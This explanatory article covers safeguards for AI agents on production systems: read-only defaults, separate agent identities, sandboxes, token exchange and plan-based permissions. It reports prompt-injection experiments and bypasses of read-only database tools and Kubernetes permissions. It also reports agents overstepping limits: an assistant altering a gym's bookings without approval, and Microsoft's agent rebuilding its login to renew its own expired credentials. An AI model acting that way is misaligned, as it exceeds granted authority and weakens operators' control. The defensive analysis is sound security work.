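# Read-only defaults, separate identities, disposable sandboxes and plan-based permissions for AI agents on production systems

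## Why restrict what an AI agent can do on a production system?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses its next action towards a goal. Software companies now let agents investigate and repair production systems, which are the live servers, databases and settings that real users depend on. For example, a shop's production system includes its order database but not the copy its programmers use for testing.

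AI agents are attractive on production systems because they can work quickly. *Introducing the new Vercel Agent* (2026), from the web hosting company Vercel, describes a typical case. A faulty release goes out at 11 pm and the checkout page starts returning errors. By the time the engineer on call has logged in, the company's agent has traced the errors to that release and recommended going back to the previous version. The engineer approves, and the errors stop less than three minutes after the alert. Vercel also acknowledges that an agent that can fix an application can break it, and a wrong command on a live system can cause an outage or destroy a database. Agents can cause harm even when no attacker is involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) described an assistant that booked gym classes for its user by changing the gym's booking system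 without approval. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

Four restrictions make this kind of access safer, and Vercel's product combines them. The agent has a read-only default, so it starts out able to inspect systems but not change them. It acts under its own identity, `vercel-agent`, so people reading the records can tell its actions from those of the person directing it. The code it writes runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the host machine or live systems. Vercel's sandbox is a disposable microVM, a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. To change anything, the agent needs plan-based permission, which is temporary and covers only the operations and targets in a plan that a person has approved. This is Vercel's account of its own product, and it includes no test results.

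### One tool call, from model to database

A language model by itself produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The software around the model, called the harness, carries out actions. It runs the loop, offers the tools and fetches credentials. A credential is a secret or token that proves identity or carries permissions, such as a database password.

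Suppose an agent has to find out why a shop's orders are failing. One call then goes as follows.

1. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, among them one named `run_sql`, with a description of the input it takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request that contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input. Here the input is the query `SELECT status, COUNT(*) FROM orders GROUP BY status`. Nothing has touched the database yet.
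3. The harness reads the request, fetches the database password and opens a connection over the network.
4. The database matches the password to an account, looks up what that account may do, runs the query and returns the counts.
5. The harness adds the counts to the conversation, and the model picks its next step.

A request to run `DELETE FROM orders` takes the same path as the query, and whoever builds the system can stop it at several points. They can leave `run_sql` off the list, but that also blocks every harmless query. The harness can inspect the input and either refuse deletions or hold them for a person to review. A network rule can block the connection. If the harness fetches the password of a read-only account, the database rejects the command.

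These points are not equally strong. A list of tools cannot separate a harmless query from a disastrous one, since both are calls to `run_sql`. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that by default the frameworks control which tools an agent has but do not authorize each call. A check in the harness can inspect the input, but it covers only the calls that pass through it. If the agent also has a shell, a tool for running arbitrary commands, and the database password is in an environment variable, a setting that every program started there can read, then a shell command can reach the database without passing the check.

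The database's own check covers both routes, but it doesn't take into account the reason for the request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that four different parties may choose the action, ask for the task, hold the credential and receive the request. The database can base its decision only on the credential, so a limit close to the data is hard to bypass but can take little account of the task. A limit in the harness can consider the task but is easier to bypass, so serious designs use both.

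### Permission, authority and the confused deputy

The database account in the example is a principal, meaning any person, program or agent that a system can recognise and grant permissions to. A permission is an allowed operation on a named resource, such as reading the `orders` table. Authority is broader and covers everything a principal can cause to happen, directly or through tools and credentials it can reach. As Karp (2026) explained in a mailing-list discussion, if you have permission to call a service, and the service updates a database in response, you have the authority to make that update.

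An agent can sometimes do far more than its direct permissions suggest. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an agent that runs in a sandbox but is allowed to start its company's deployment pipeline, the automated process that tests and releases code. Because the pipeline holds production credentials, the agent can change production by writing a script and starting the pipeline, even though it has no permissions on any production server.

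Much of this surplus is ambient authority, meaning permissions that any code running in a given place can use, whether or not its task needs them. The code doesn't have to state which permission it is using or why. The password in the environment variable is an example. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares ambient authority to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens for anyone on its list.

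That omission makes possible a confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that unwittingly uses them for someone who lacks them. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story from the computing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing file. A user who had learned that file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost. The compiler should have used its own authority for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one it was using.

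An agent's permissions determine its blast radius, the most damage that one mistake or one compromised agent could do. An agent with an engineer's login could do as much damage as the engineer, while one that can only read a single table can at worst leak that table.

### Why agents strain older access control

Traditional access control starts from a known program. The maker of an Android app knows what the app is for and declares the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can compare the declaration with the code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that with an agent, the reviewer has no such code to examine, only a task in ordinary language. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent should be allowed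 only to open that issue and write in its comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions should change. But the agent's context already contains text from the page, which an outsider may have written, and that text could mislead a system that derives the new permissions from the context. Wiping the context is secure, but the agent then loses what it has learned.

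Text from outsiders also poses a risk through prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in the data it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. On a production system, such text may arrive in an error log, a support ticket or a comment in the source code. David C argues that programmers could fix SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model works without that separation, predicting the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. He therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed. Filtering out every instruction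 would not work because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, an agent has to take some instructions from what it reads, such as a tool's documentation.

Agents also tend to inherit a person's full access, or more. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, describes a hypothetical agent that installs updates and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. A human administrator with the same access might have asked why anyone wanted the logs deleted. Broad access is tolerable in people partly because they hesitate over such requests, but an agent can make its next call as soon as the last result arrives, long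 before anyone is watching.

Goel measured some of these risks in a small experiment with a simple agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had five tools and ran each scenario ten times. Without safeguards, the agent used the shell in 40% of runs of a task that only required reading and writing files, followed instructions planted in a code repository in 90%, and reached secrets in environment variables in 100%. In a fourth scenario, scripts in a pipeline sent secrets out in every run. Goel designed the scenarios to bring out these risks, and newer models have replaced GPT-5.1, so the rates are weak evidence of how often deployed agents misbehave. The 40% figure is still instructive because the agent used a more powerful tool than the job needed when nobody was attacking it.

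### Instructions and enforced limits

The simplest safeguard is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never delete production data", but the model reads it in the same stream of text as the logs and tickets. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) report that in the open-source agents they studied, only the model enforces the security guidance in the instruction files, so later context can bypass it.

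Training shapes an agent's behaviour more deeply than a prompt does, but the assurance it gives is still statistical. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a gatekeeper that denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A real attacker does better, because each attempt can build on what the last one revealed.

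A limit enforced outside the model holds regardless of the model's input. If the agent's database account lacks permission to delete, `DELETE FROM orders` fails every time. Pirch and colleagues compare this arrangement to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel, the core that controls what each program can access. An operating system can keep users' files separate on a shared computer even if the users aren't trusted.

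Putting a limit outside the model is not quite enough, because the agent's own tools may still be able to alter it. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed input, so an attacker who compromised one would face few barriers to controlling the other. The limit also has to be the right one, because a rule that allows an operation also allows its harmful uses. Instructions and training still help there by making bad requests rarer.

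### The principles behind the four restrictions

None of the ideas behind these restrictions is new. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers, and five of them provide most of the justification for restricting AI agents on production systems.

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the permissions its job needs. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. All four restrictions draw on this principle, the sandbox most directly, because code under test needs a copy of the project but not the live database's password. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), remark that the principle could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. For an agent that can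 start a deployment pipeline, only least authority offers much protection.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. The check works only if the system can reliably tell where each request came from, so an agent needs its own identity. Under an engineer's login, the agent's requests look the same as the engineer's. Plan-based permission also needs complete mediation, because a person or program has to compare each call with the plan. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives a modern example, in which an attacker takes over one component of a customer-support agent and the agent keeps relying on approvals stored at start-up. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become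 standard security practice but complete mediation had not. The missing per-call checks in agent frameworks suggest that this has changed little.

Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock requiring two keys is safer than a lock requiring one. Plan-based permission applies it by having the agent propose a plan and a person approve it, so a misled agent does no damage unless the person errs too. How often the person errs depends partly on whether the system follows the principle of psychological acceptability, which is that protection should be easy to use correctly and match how users think about what they are protecting. An engineer can judge a plan to return to yesterday's release, but may well approve forty separate database commands without reading them.

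The read-only default is based on the principle of fail-safe defaults, which says that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this principle because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, the agent's call fails and somebody soon notices, whereas a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed until the agent does what should have been forbidden. A read-only default applies this reasoning only to changes, because it allows reading from the start.

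## What does read-only access prevent, and what does it leave open?

If every route from an agent to a production system blocks writes, the agent cannot delete the orders table, even if it misunderstands its task or an attacker has planted instructions in the logs. This protection is valuable, but it depends on what each system counts as a read. Databases, cloud providers and tool servers define reads differently, and a few operations they classify as reads can change a system or even run commands. A read-only agent can also do harm just by reading, for example by learning a password and passing it on.

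### How each layer refuses a write

In a database, the read-only limit should be set on the account the agent uses. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, calls its accounts roles, and an administrator grants each role its permissions. *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends a dedicated read-only role with three permissions: `CONNECT` to open the database, `USAGE` to reach a schema (a named group of tables) and `SELECT` to read the tables. The bulletin also recommends forcing the role's transactions to be read-only. If the agent then tries to delete a schema, PostgreSQL returns the error `cannot execute DROP SCHEMA in a read-only transaction`.

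AWS issued this advice because its own tool server for PostgreSQL enforced the read-only limit by comparing each query with a list of forbidden inputs. The list was incomplete, so crafted SQL could modify data. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reported that a `COPY ... TO PROGRAM` statement could bypass the same component and run operating-system commands on the machine that hosted the database. Datadog Security Labs found a different flaw in another PostgreSQL tool server, which wrapped every query in a read-only transaction but accepted several statements at once. A query that began with `COMMIT` ended the transaction, and the next statement ran outside it. In each case, using a database role without write permission would have prevented the change to the data.

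Cloud providers control access action by action. *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts the actions in AWS services into five levels. The examples come from AWS's file storage service, S3, and its identity service, IAM.

| Access level | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | Seeing that a resource exists, but not its contents | `ListBucket` |
| Read | Reading contents and attributes | `GetObject` |
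| Tagging | Changing only the tags on a resource | `TagRole` |
| Write | Creating, deleting or modifying a resource | `DeleteBucket` |
| Permissions management | Changing who may do what | `PutBucketPolicy` |

A read-only agent gets the first two levels, List and Read. Read exposes much more than List, because it lets the agent open last night's backup and see everything in it, rather than only confirm that the backup exists. The levels also don't depend on how sensitive a file is, so `GetObject` has the same level whether it fetches the company logo or the payroll. An administrator who wants to allow one but not the other has to name the resources as well as the actions.

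Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in containers across many machines, expresses permissions as verbs on resources, such as `get` on a list of containers. A role limited to the `get` verb is not read-only if it includes the resource `nodes/proxy`, which gives access to the kubelet, the program that manages containers on each machine. The kubelet can run a command inside a container over a WebSocket, a two-way connection that opens with an HTTP GET request. It treats that request as a read and checks only for the `get` verb. Anyone with `get` on `nodes/proxy` can therefore run commands in any container on the machine.

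Monitoring tools routinely hold this permission, as Kubernetes (2026) acknowledged in a release announcement. An investigating agent needs much the same data, so a team could easily give it the same role. The Kubernetes documentation now warns that the permission is not read-only and recommends narrower ones, which version 1.36 makes generally available. It also warns that the Kubernetes audit log does not record direct access to the kubelet.

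Agents often reach all these systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools. An MCP server can leave out its writing tools. GitHub offers such a read-only mode, and *Model Context Protocol* (2026), a post from the standard's maintainers, reports that about 17% of users enable it. The mode prevents ordinary mistakes, but the credential behind the server may still permit writes, as AWS's flawed tool server showed. A server that had only reading tools when someone reviewed it can also add a deleting tool later. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), the application that runs the agent typically gets its tool list from the server and offers every tool on it to the model.

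### The read-only label

MCP also lets a server mark a tool as read-only with the `readOnlyHint` annotation. A host can then skip the confirmation prompt for that tool. If the server omits the annotation, the standard's default is to treat the tool as able to write and possibly destructive.

The annotation is only a hint. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, and nothing in the protocol will stop the call. When Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, reviewed the original proposal, he asked how a client could use a flag that it could not trust. The standard requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A company can reasonably rely on the labels on tool servers it runs itself, but whoever runs an outside server also writes the labels that are supposed to restrain it.

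Labels are also scarce. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations of any kind on only 325 of 1,856 tools. Written descriptions are more common but sometimes wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated checker to compare tools' descriptions with their code, and found mismatches in 1,907 of 19,200 tools. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects. One tool was described as a way to "execute SQL queries safely" on a salaries database, but its code ran any SQL it received and committed the changes. Most of these errors can be explained without malice, since programmers change code and forget to update the description.

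Some hosts nevertheless act on the labels. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts and programming kits, and found that the code editor VS Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only. It also estimated the effect of every host asking for approval except where a label declared a tool read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of pairings between a host and a destructive tool, the tool would still run unapproved because its label was wrong. Including destructive tools that the study's detection program had missed raised the figure to at least 10.6%. That would be a big improvement on current defaults, but the failure rate is too high for a team to treat the labels as a barrier.

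### A token that opens too much

Read-only access alone does not limit which data an agent may read. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub's MCP server. The user logs in with a classic access token, a secret string that carries the broad `repo` scope (a named bundle of permissions). This gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository (a project's store of code and discussions) the user can access. To summarize one repository's open issues, the agent needs only two reading tools in that repository.

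If the user can reach 50 repositories, as in the paper's later worked example, the token allows around 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, and the task needs two of them. Removing the 16 tools that can write would still leave about 1,200 combinations, including every way of reading the user's private code.

Attackers can exploit access that an agent doesn't need for its task. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A read-only token might have blocked the publishing, at least through GitHub itself, but not the reading. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which users can restrict to chosen repositories and operations. A token that allowed only reading in the public repository would have prevented the whole attack. But a token that narrow may not cover the user's next request.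 Fixing a failing build would require write access, and the task after that may involve another repository.

### What reading can damage

Reading a secret, unlike reading other data, can give an agent more permissions. An agent with a read-only account that finds an administrator's database password in a configuration file can do whatever the administrator can, provided one of its tools can open a connection. AWS advises against connecting a tool server as a superuser, a role that bypasses most permission checks, partly because superusers can read the tables where PostgreSQL keeps credentials.

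Personal data is a different problem because restoring a backup can't make it secret again. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a person has to approve each reply, the agent has already read the sensitive records by then and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. If an outside company runs the model, what the agent reads may also go to that company during normal operation.

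An agent with read-only access can still leak data, and the ways it can do so are easy to overlook because many of them look like reads. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool that can make a web request can carry stolen information out. The agent might fetch a page or display an image from an address that contains the secret, and the attacker's server only has to record that address. Even a link can work if the user clicks it.

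Reads also consume resources. A query that scans every order ever placed changes no data, but it competes with customers for processor and disk. During an outage the system may already be overloaded, and an agent can issue queries much faster than an engineer can type them. A tool can also add to the load without the user knowing. Shi and colleagues give the example of a file search that first indexes the entire disk. Google's engineers, whose systems query many data sources in parallel when an alert arrives, require agent-specific rate limits and automatic cut-offs for runaway loops. Teams can also set a time limit on each query or direct the agent to a copy of the database.

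Finally, some supposed reads have side effects. AWS lists `GenerateCredentialReport` as a Read action in its identity service, although the action creates a report. When Vercel's agent opens a protected preview of a website, it can create a temporary share link without asking. It revokes the link afterwards, and if that fails, the link expires 15 minutes after creation. A team could reasonably accept both effects, but the Kubernetes permission shows why it should still check each supposed read.

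### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three capabilities that lets an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The attacker hides an instruction in the content, and the agent follows it by collecting private data and sending it out. This attack fails if any of the three capabilities is missing. The GitHub server had all three, since it could read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other people can see.

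The danger comes from combining tools, so nobody can find it by reviewing each tool separately. A tool that searches email may be safe in one session but become dangerous in the next if the user adds a web browser.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
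- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs a person's approval or another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes to a system as well as messages out of it. The rule therefore covers both sabotage and theft.

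An agent that investigates production incidents will usually handle both untrusted text and private data, because error logs contain text that outsiders typed into forms, and the cause of a fault may lie in customer records. A read-only default stops the agent from changing state, but it may still be able to communicate externally. It therefore also needs limits on outgoing network traffic, usually set in its sandbox.

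The read-only restriction has to cover every tool the agent has. In an experiment by Yao and colleagues, a user asked agents to list some notes and delete one called "old draft". The listing tool was read-only, but the text it returned included an instruction to delete the user's tax records too. Four of the five models tested followed that instruction in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. All five were low-cost models, so the rate may not apply to stronger ones, but any tool that reads data can bring in an instruction that leads the agent to misuse a tool that writes.

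Both rules are harder to apply once an agent has read a secret, because revoking its access to the file does not remove the text from its context, the running record that the model processes at every step. Parkinson and colleagues therefore call such properties "sticky". In their proposed system, a session that has ever had access to private data stays marked as such until the system discards the context, and any smaller agents it starts inherit the mark.

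In a simulation in the paper, an agent summarising issues in a public repository meets a planted instruction to gather the user's private code and publish it. The agent obtains temporary read access to eight private repositories. Four minutes after the first of these requests, it asks to open a pull request in the public repository, and the system refuses because the session would then have all three properties. The agent asks again after its access to the private repositories has ended, when a check of its current permissions alone would find nothing wrong. The system still refuses, because the private code may be in the agent's context. The simulation uses numbers chosen to illustrate the model, so it demonstrates the model's logic but is not evidence of how real agents behave.

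The order of an agent's actions can also make a session safer. Meta suggests that an agent could first browse the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. In the reverse order, the agent could carry private data to the web. Starting a new session with an empty context also works, though Parkinson and colleagues warn that this doesn't help if the new session soon acquires the same three properties.

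Sticky marks can block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project. That task combines all three properties, so the system stops the agent until the owner approves an exception or a trusted process cleans the material. Meta also says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads only trusted text can satisfy the rule and still delete a database by misunderstanding its task. The read-only default guards against that deletion, so a production agent needs both protections.

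### Environment variables in Vercel's agent

Vercel's permissions show how hard it is to decide which reads are safe. According to the company's documentation, its agent can read projects, logs, traffic data and environment variables without approval, although the variables often hold passwords and keys for outside services. Some other reads need an approved plan because Vercel has no read-only scope for them, and the scopes that cover them also let the agent use or change something.

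This arrangement makes sense if the aim is to prevent changes. A scope that includes writing is dangerous even if the agent only intends to read, so a person should review it first. But which reads wait for approval then depends on how Vercel has bundled its permissions, not on how sensitive the data is. An agent may need a plan to read a non-sensitive setting but not to read a live payment key.

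There is a good practical reason to let an agent read variables without asking. A missing or mistyped variable is a common cause of failed releases, and having to ask first would slow the agent down in the work it is meant to do. However, the agent could often find such a fault from the variables' names, without seeing their values.

Vercel's documentation adds that the agent must not repeat secrets in its answers and should refer to them by name. This rule covers only the agent's output. The secret still enters the context, where an attacker could try to extract it with a planted instruction. The agent can also create pull requests without an approved plan, although Vercel has designed it to do so only when the user asks for one or for a fix, or accepts its offer. If the repository is public, so is the pull request. The logs can contain outsiders' text, the variables can contain secrets,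 and GitHub provides a channel out, so all three parts of the trifecta can be present before the agent needs to propose a plan. Security then depends on how reliably the model follows its instructions and on any filters Vercel applies, and the company has published no measurements of either.

### What read-only help achieves in an incident

The best available figures for the benefits come from *AI in SRE*, in which Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and other Google engineers describe the company's use of AI in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running. They report results as mean time to mitigate, the average time it takes to stop an incident's harm. The harm may stop well before anyone repairs the cause.

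One of Google's tools reads monitoring data, logs, playbooks (written instructions for handling known problems) and records of similar incidents, then gives the on-call engineer an "incident hypothesis" that suggests a likely cause and ways to check it. In an A/B test, which compares cases with and without the tool, the hypotheses cut mean time to mitigate by 10%, or six minutes for an incident that would have lasted an hour. The comparison is sound, and it isolates the value of information because a person still had to make every change. But Google does not report how many incidents it tested or the margin of error.

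Google reports a larger reduction, roughly 44%, for its investigation dashboards, which gather the evidence for an incident on one screen and run more than a hundred automated checks written by different product teams. This figure applies to "supported incidents", and the paper doesn't explain what Google compared them with. Incidents that a team has already written a check for may be more familiar, and so easier to resolve, than the rest. Engineers can also start repairs directly from the dashboards, so part of the reduction may come from faster action. The 10% figure is therefore the better guide to what reading alone contributes, though both figures are Google's own and no outsider has reproduced them.

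An agent with read-only access can still gather information quickly. Google's AI Alert, which is read-only, typically has about two minutes to gather evidence before it passes an alert to an engineer. It links each finding to its source so the engineer can check it.

A read-only agent cannot return to the previous release, restart a failed program, add capacity or direct traffic away from a broken data centre. It also cannot test a theory by changing something, such as restarting one server to see whether its errors stop, even though that may be the quickest way to tell two causes apart. If the first repair fails, the agent can see that the errors are continuing and suggest another, but it has to wait for a person to carry out each attempt.

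In Vercel's example of the faulty release at 11 pm, a strictly read-only agent would still have found the cause before the engineer logged in, but the engineer would have had to perform the rollback as well as approve it. That is little extra work for a single rollback, but it grows when a repair takes several steps or many incidents happen at once. Google expects AI-written code to multiply the number of changes its engineers must handle, and it already lets another agent, AI Operator, carry out repairs. AI Operator needs a person's approval for critical operations but not for minor incidents.

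## Under whose identity should an agent act?

When an agent restarts a server or reads a customer's order, the receiving system has to attribute the request to an identity. Companies handle this in three ways. In impersonation, the agent presents a user's credentials, and the system cannot distinguish its requests from the user's. With a shared service account, the agent logs in to an account that belongs to no particular person and may also be used by other programs. In delegation, the agent has its own identity and acts on behalf of a named user, who has granted it part of their authority.

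| Arrangement | Who appears in the log | Whose permissions apply | What the company can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | The user | The user's | Often only the user's own login or token |
| Shared service account | The account | The account's, whoever is asking | The account's key, which cuts off every program using it |
| Own identity, acting for a user | The agent and the user | Ideally, only those that both hold | The agent, or its right to act for one user |

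Suppose rows start disappearing from the orders table at 2 am. Under impersonation, the deletions are logged under the name of Maya, the engineer on call, and her colleagues can't tell from the log whether she or her agent ran them. Stopping the agent may mean locking Maya out while she is trying to repair the damage. With a shared account, any of several programs, or anyone who can instruct them, could be responsible. With delegation, the log shows that the agent deleted the rows on Maya's behalf, and the company can revoke only the agent's access.

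Impersonation is common because it takes little effort. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute, reports that people now routinely give their own credentials to agents, and that a coding agent running under a developer's local account also impersonates the developer. Shared keys are common too. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys (secret strings that give programs access to a service) and only 21.9% treated agents as principals in their own right.

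Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google requires agents to have identities separate from human users, authenticate strongly and receive access only on demand. Google forbids agents to run on their developers' standing credentials, because one bad prompt could then bring down its serving systems worldwide. A separate identity wouldn't prevent that by itself, since an administrator could give it the same broad access, so the protection comes from granting access only when a task needs it.

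### A token that names both parties

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a user give an application limited access without handing over a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends it so that a program can trade one token for another that fits the next call. It is a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. If Maya asks the shop's repair agent why orders are failing, the exchange can go as follows.

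1. Maya logs in, and the company's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, gives her session a token. A field called `may_act` can name the repair agent as a party allowed to act for her.
2. The agent's harness obtains a second token, which identifies the agent.
3. The harness sends both to the authorization server, Maya's as the `subject_token` and the agent's as the `actor_token`. It also names the service it wants to use and the scope it needs.
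4. The server validates the tokens and applies the company's policy. For example, it can check that `may_act` names this agent.
5. The server issues a new token with an expiry time.
6. The harness presents the new token to the orders service, which decides whether to allow the call.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.shop.example",
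  "exp": 1796432400,
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "sub": "maya@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "repair-agent@shop.example" }
}
```

The main `sub` (subject) field names Maya, and the `act` (actor) field names the agent. The other fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, and the scope, which lets the agent only read orders. The orders service can log both names.

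If the harness sends only Maya's token, the new token will name only Maya and the agent will impersonate her. Even when the harness sends both tokens, the authorization server decides whether the new one names both Maya and the agent. Jones and colleagues leave such policy to each deployment. The token format can record a delegation, but the company has to limit it, because a badly configured server could issue the agent a scope that Maya lacks.

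Many older services cannot process these tokens. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, suggests placing a gateway in front of them. The gateway exchanges the detailed token for the plain API key that the service requires. The service may then log only the key, so the gateway has to record who made each request.

### Proving which program is asking

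In the second step, the agent needs a way to prove that it is the repair agent. NIST points out that a permanent API key, the simplest option, proves nothing about its holder. Anyone who finds the key in a configuration file or log can use it.

Workload identity avoids the need for a permanent key by basing a program's identity on what the surrounding infrastructure can verify. The best-known standard is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks properties of the running process, such as which machine and cloud account it is on, then issues a signed document that gives the process a name, such as `spiffe://shop.example/repair-agent`. The document expires after a short time, and SPIRE replaces it automatically.

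Workload identity works well inside one company, but South notes that it depends on controlling the infrastructure, so an outside service cannot independently check the name. It also reveals little about what the agent will do, because it "authenticates the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues write. An agent following an attacker's instructions still has a valid identity document.

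Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft because a stolen token works only until it expires. NIST also recommends using a standard called DPoP to tie a token to a private key, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key.

Credential expiry is less useful if the agent can renew its own access. Microsoft reports that during an early test of Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs cloud systems, the agent's GitHub token expired while it was creating a pull request. Without any attacker involved, the agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure and prompted a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens, including one that could obtain more tokens, to its file system. Microsoft now issues and renews credentials outside the agent's sandbox, and each credential works for only one tool call, destination and operation.

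### The directing user's permissions as a ceiling

A new identity sounds like a new source of power, because accounts usually come with permissions. However, a system can use the agent's name for its records and still refuse any call that the person directing the agent could not have made. The agent's permissions for a task are then an intersection:

allowed = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ permissions granted for the task

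Suppose Maya may read orders, issue refunds and restart servers, while the agent may read orders, read server logs and restart servers. When Maya directs the agent, it can at most read orders and restart servers, so it cannot issue refunds for her. Tom, a trainee, may only read orders. When he directs the agent, it can only read orders, so he cannot use it to restart a server.

The drawback of the cap is that the agent cannot read the server logs for either of them, even if the answer to their question is there. Ordinary software often lets people make changes through it that they could not make directly. A customer who cancels an order, for example, changes a database that she cannot log in to. But a cancel button runs fixed code that does one thing, whereas an agent with broad access decides what to do partly from what the requester tells it, so a clever requester may get much more than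 the company intended. The company can still help Tom by building a narrow tool, such as one that returns the error code for a single order, and giving him permission to call it.

Capping an agent's permissions at those of the directing user restricts it little when that user is an administrator, unless the agent's own permissions or those for the task are narrower. The cap stops people from using the agent to do things they aren't authorized to do, but containing the agent's own mistakes depends mostly on plan-based permissions.

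Sometimes an agent acts without anyone directing it. Vercel's and Microsoft's agents, for example, can start investigating when an alert arrives, before any person joins. Jones and colleagues observe that a principal acting on its own behalf is neither delegating nor impersonating. In that case, only the agent's own permissions limit what it can do, which is a good reason to keep them read-only. If an engineer later approves a repair, the system can limit the agent to that engineer's permissions.

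### Borrowing power from a shared agent

The rule is hardest to apply to an agent that a whole team shares. Microsoft's earlier documentation for Azure SRE Agent describes a design in which the agent acts through its own privileged identity, whoever is asking. In its example, a junior engineer asks why an application cannot connect, and the agent finds an invalid connection setting. The engineer then asks for a fix, but their role does not allow it, so the agent sends a plan to an administrator.

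This design prevents unauthorized changes better than it prevents unauthorized access to information. An administrator has to approve the repair, but the agent diagnoses the problem using its own permissions rather than the engineer's. An engineer with few permissions could therefore learn things from the agent that they could not look up directly.

In its later account, after a year of running the agent in production, Microsoft recognises that a shared agent with one identity, one memory and one set of tools is a confused deputy. A low-privilege user can borrow capabilities directly, for instance through a connector (a ready-made link to another service) that uses someone else's access. The user can also change something that a more privileged session later relies on.

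Shared memory makes the second route easy to miss. Suppose Tom tells the agent to remember that one server's health check is unreliable and can be skipped. A week later, Maya asks the agent to shut down unused servers. The agent recalls Tom's advice, skips the check and shuts down a server that customers are using. Every token correctly names Maya, and she has permission to shut down servers, so the cap allows every call. Tom never received Maya's permissions, but he influenced an action he could not have taken himself.

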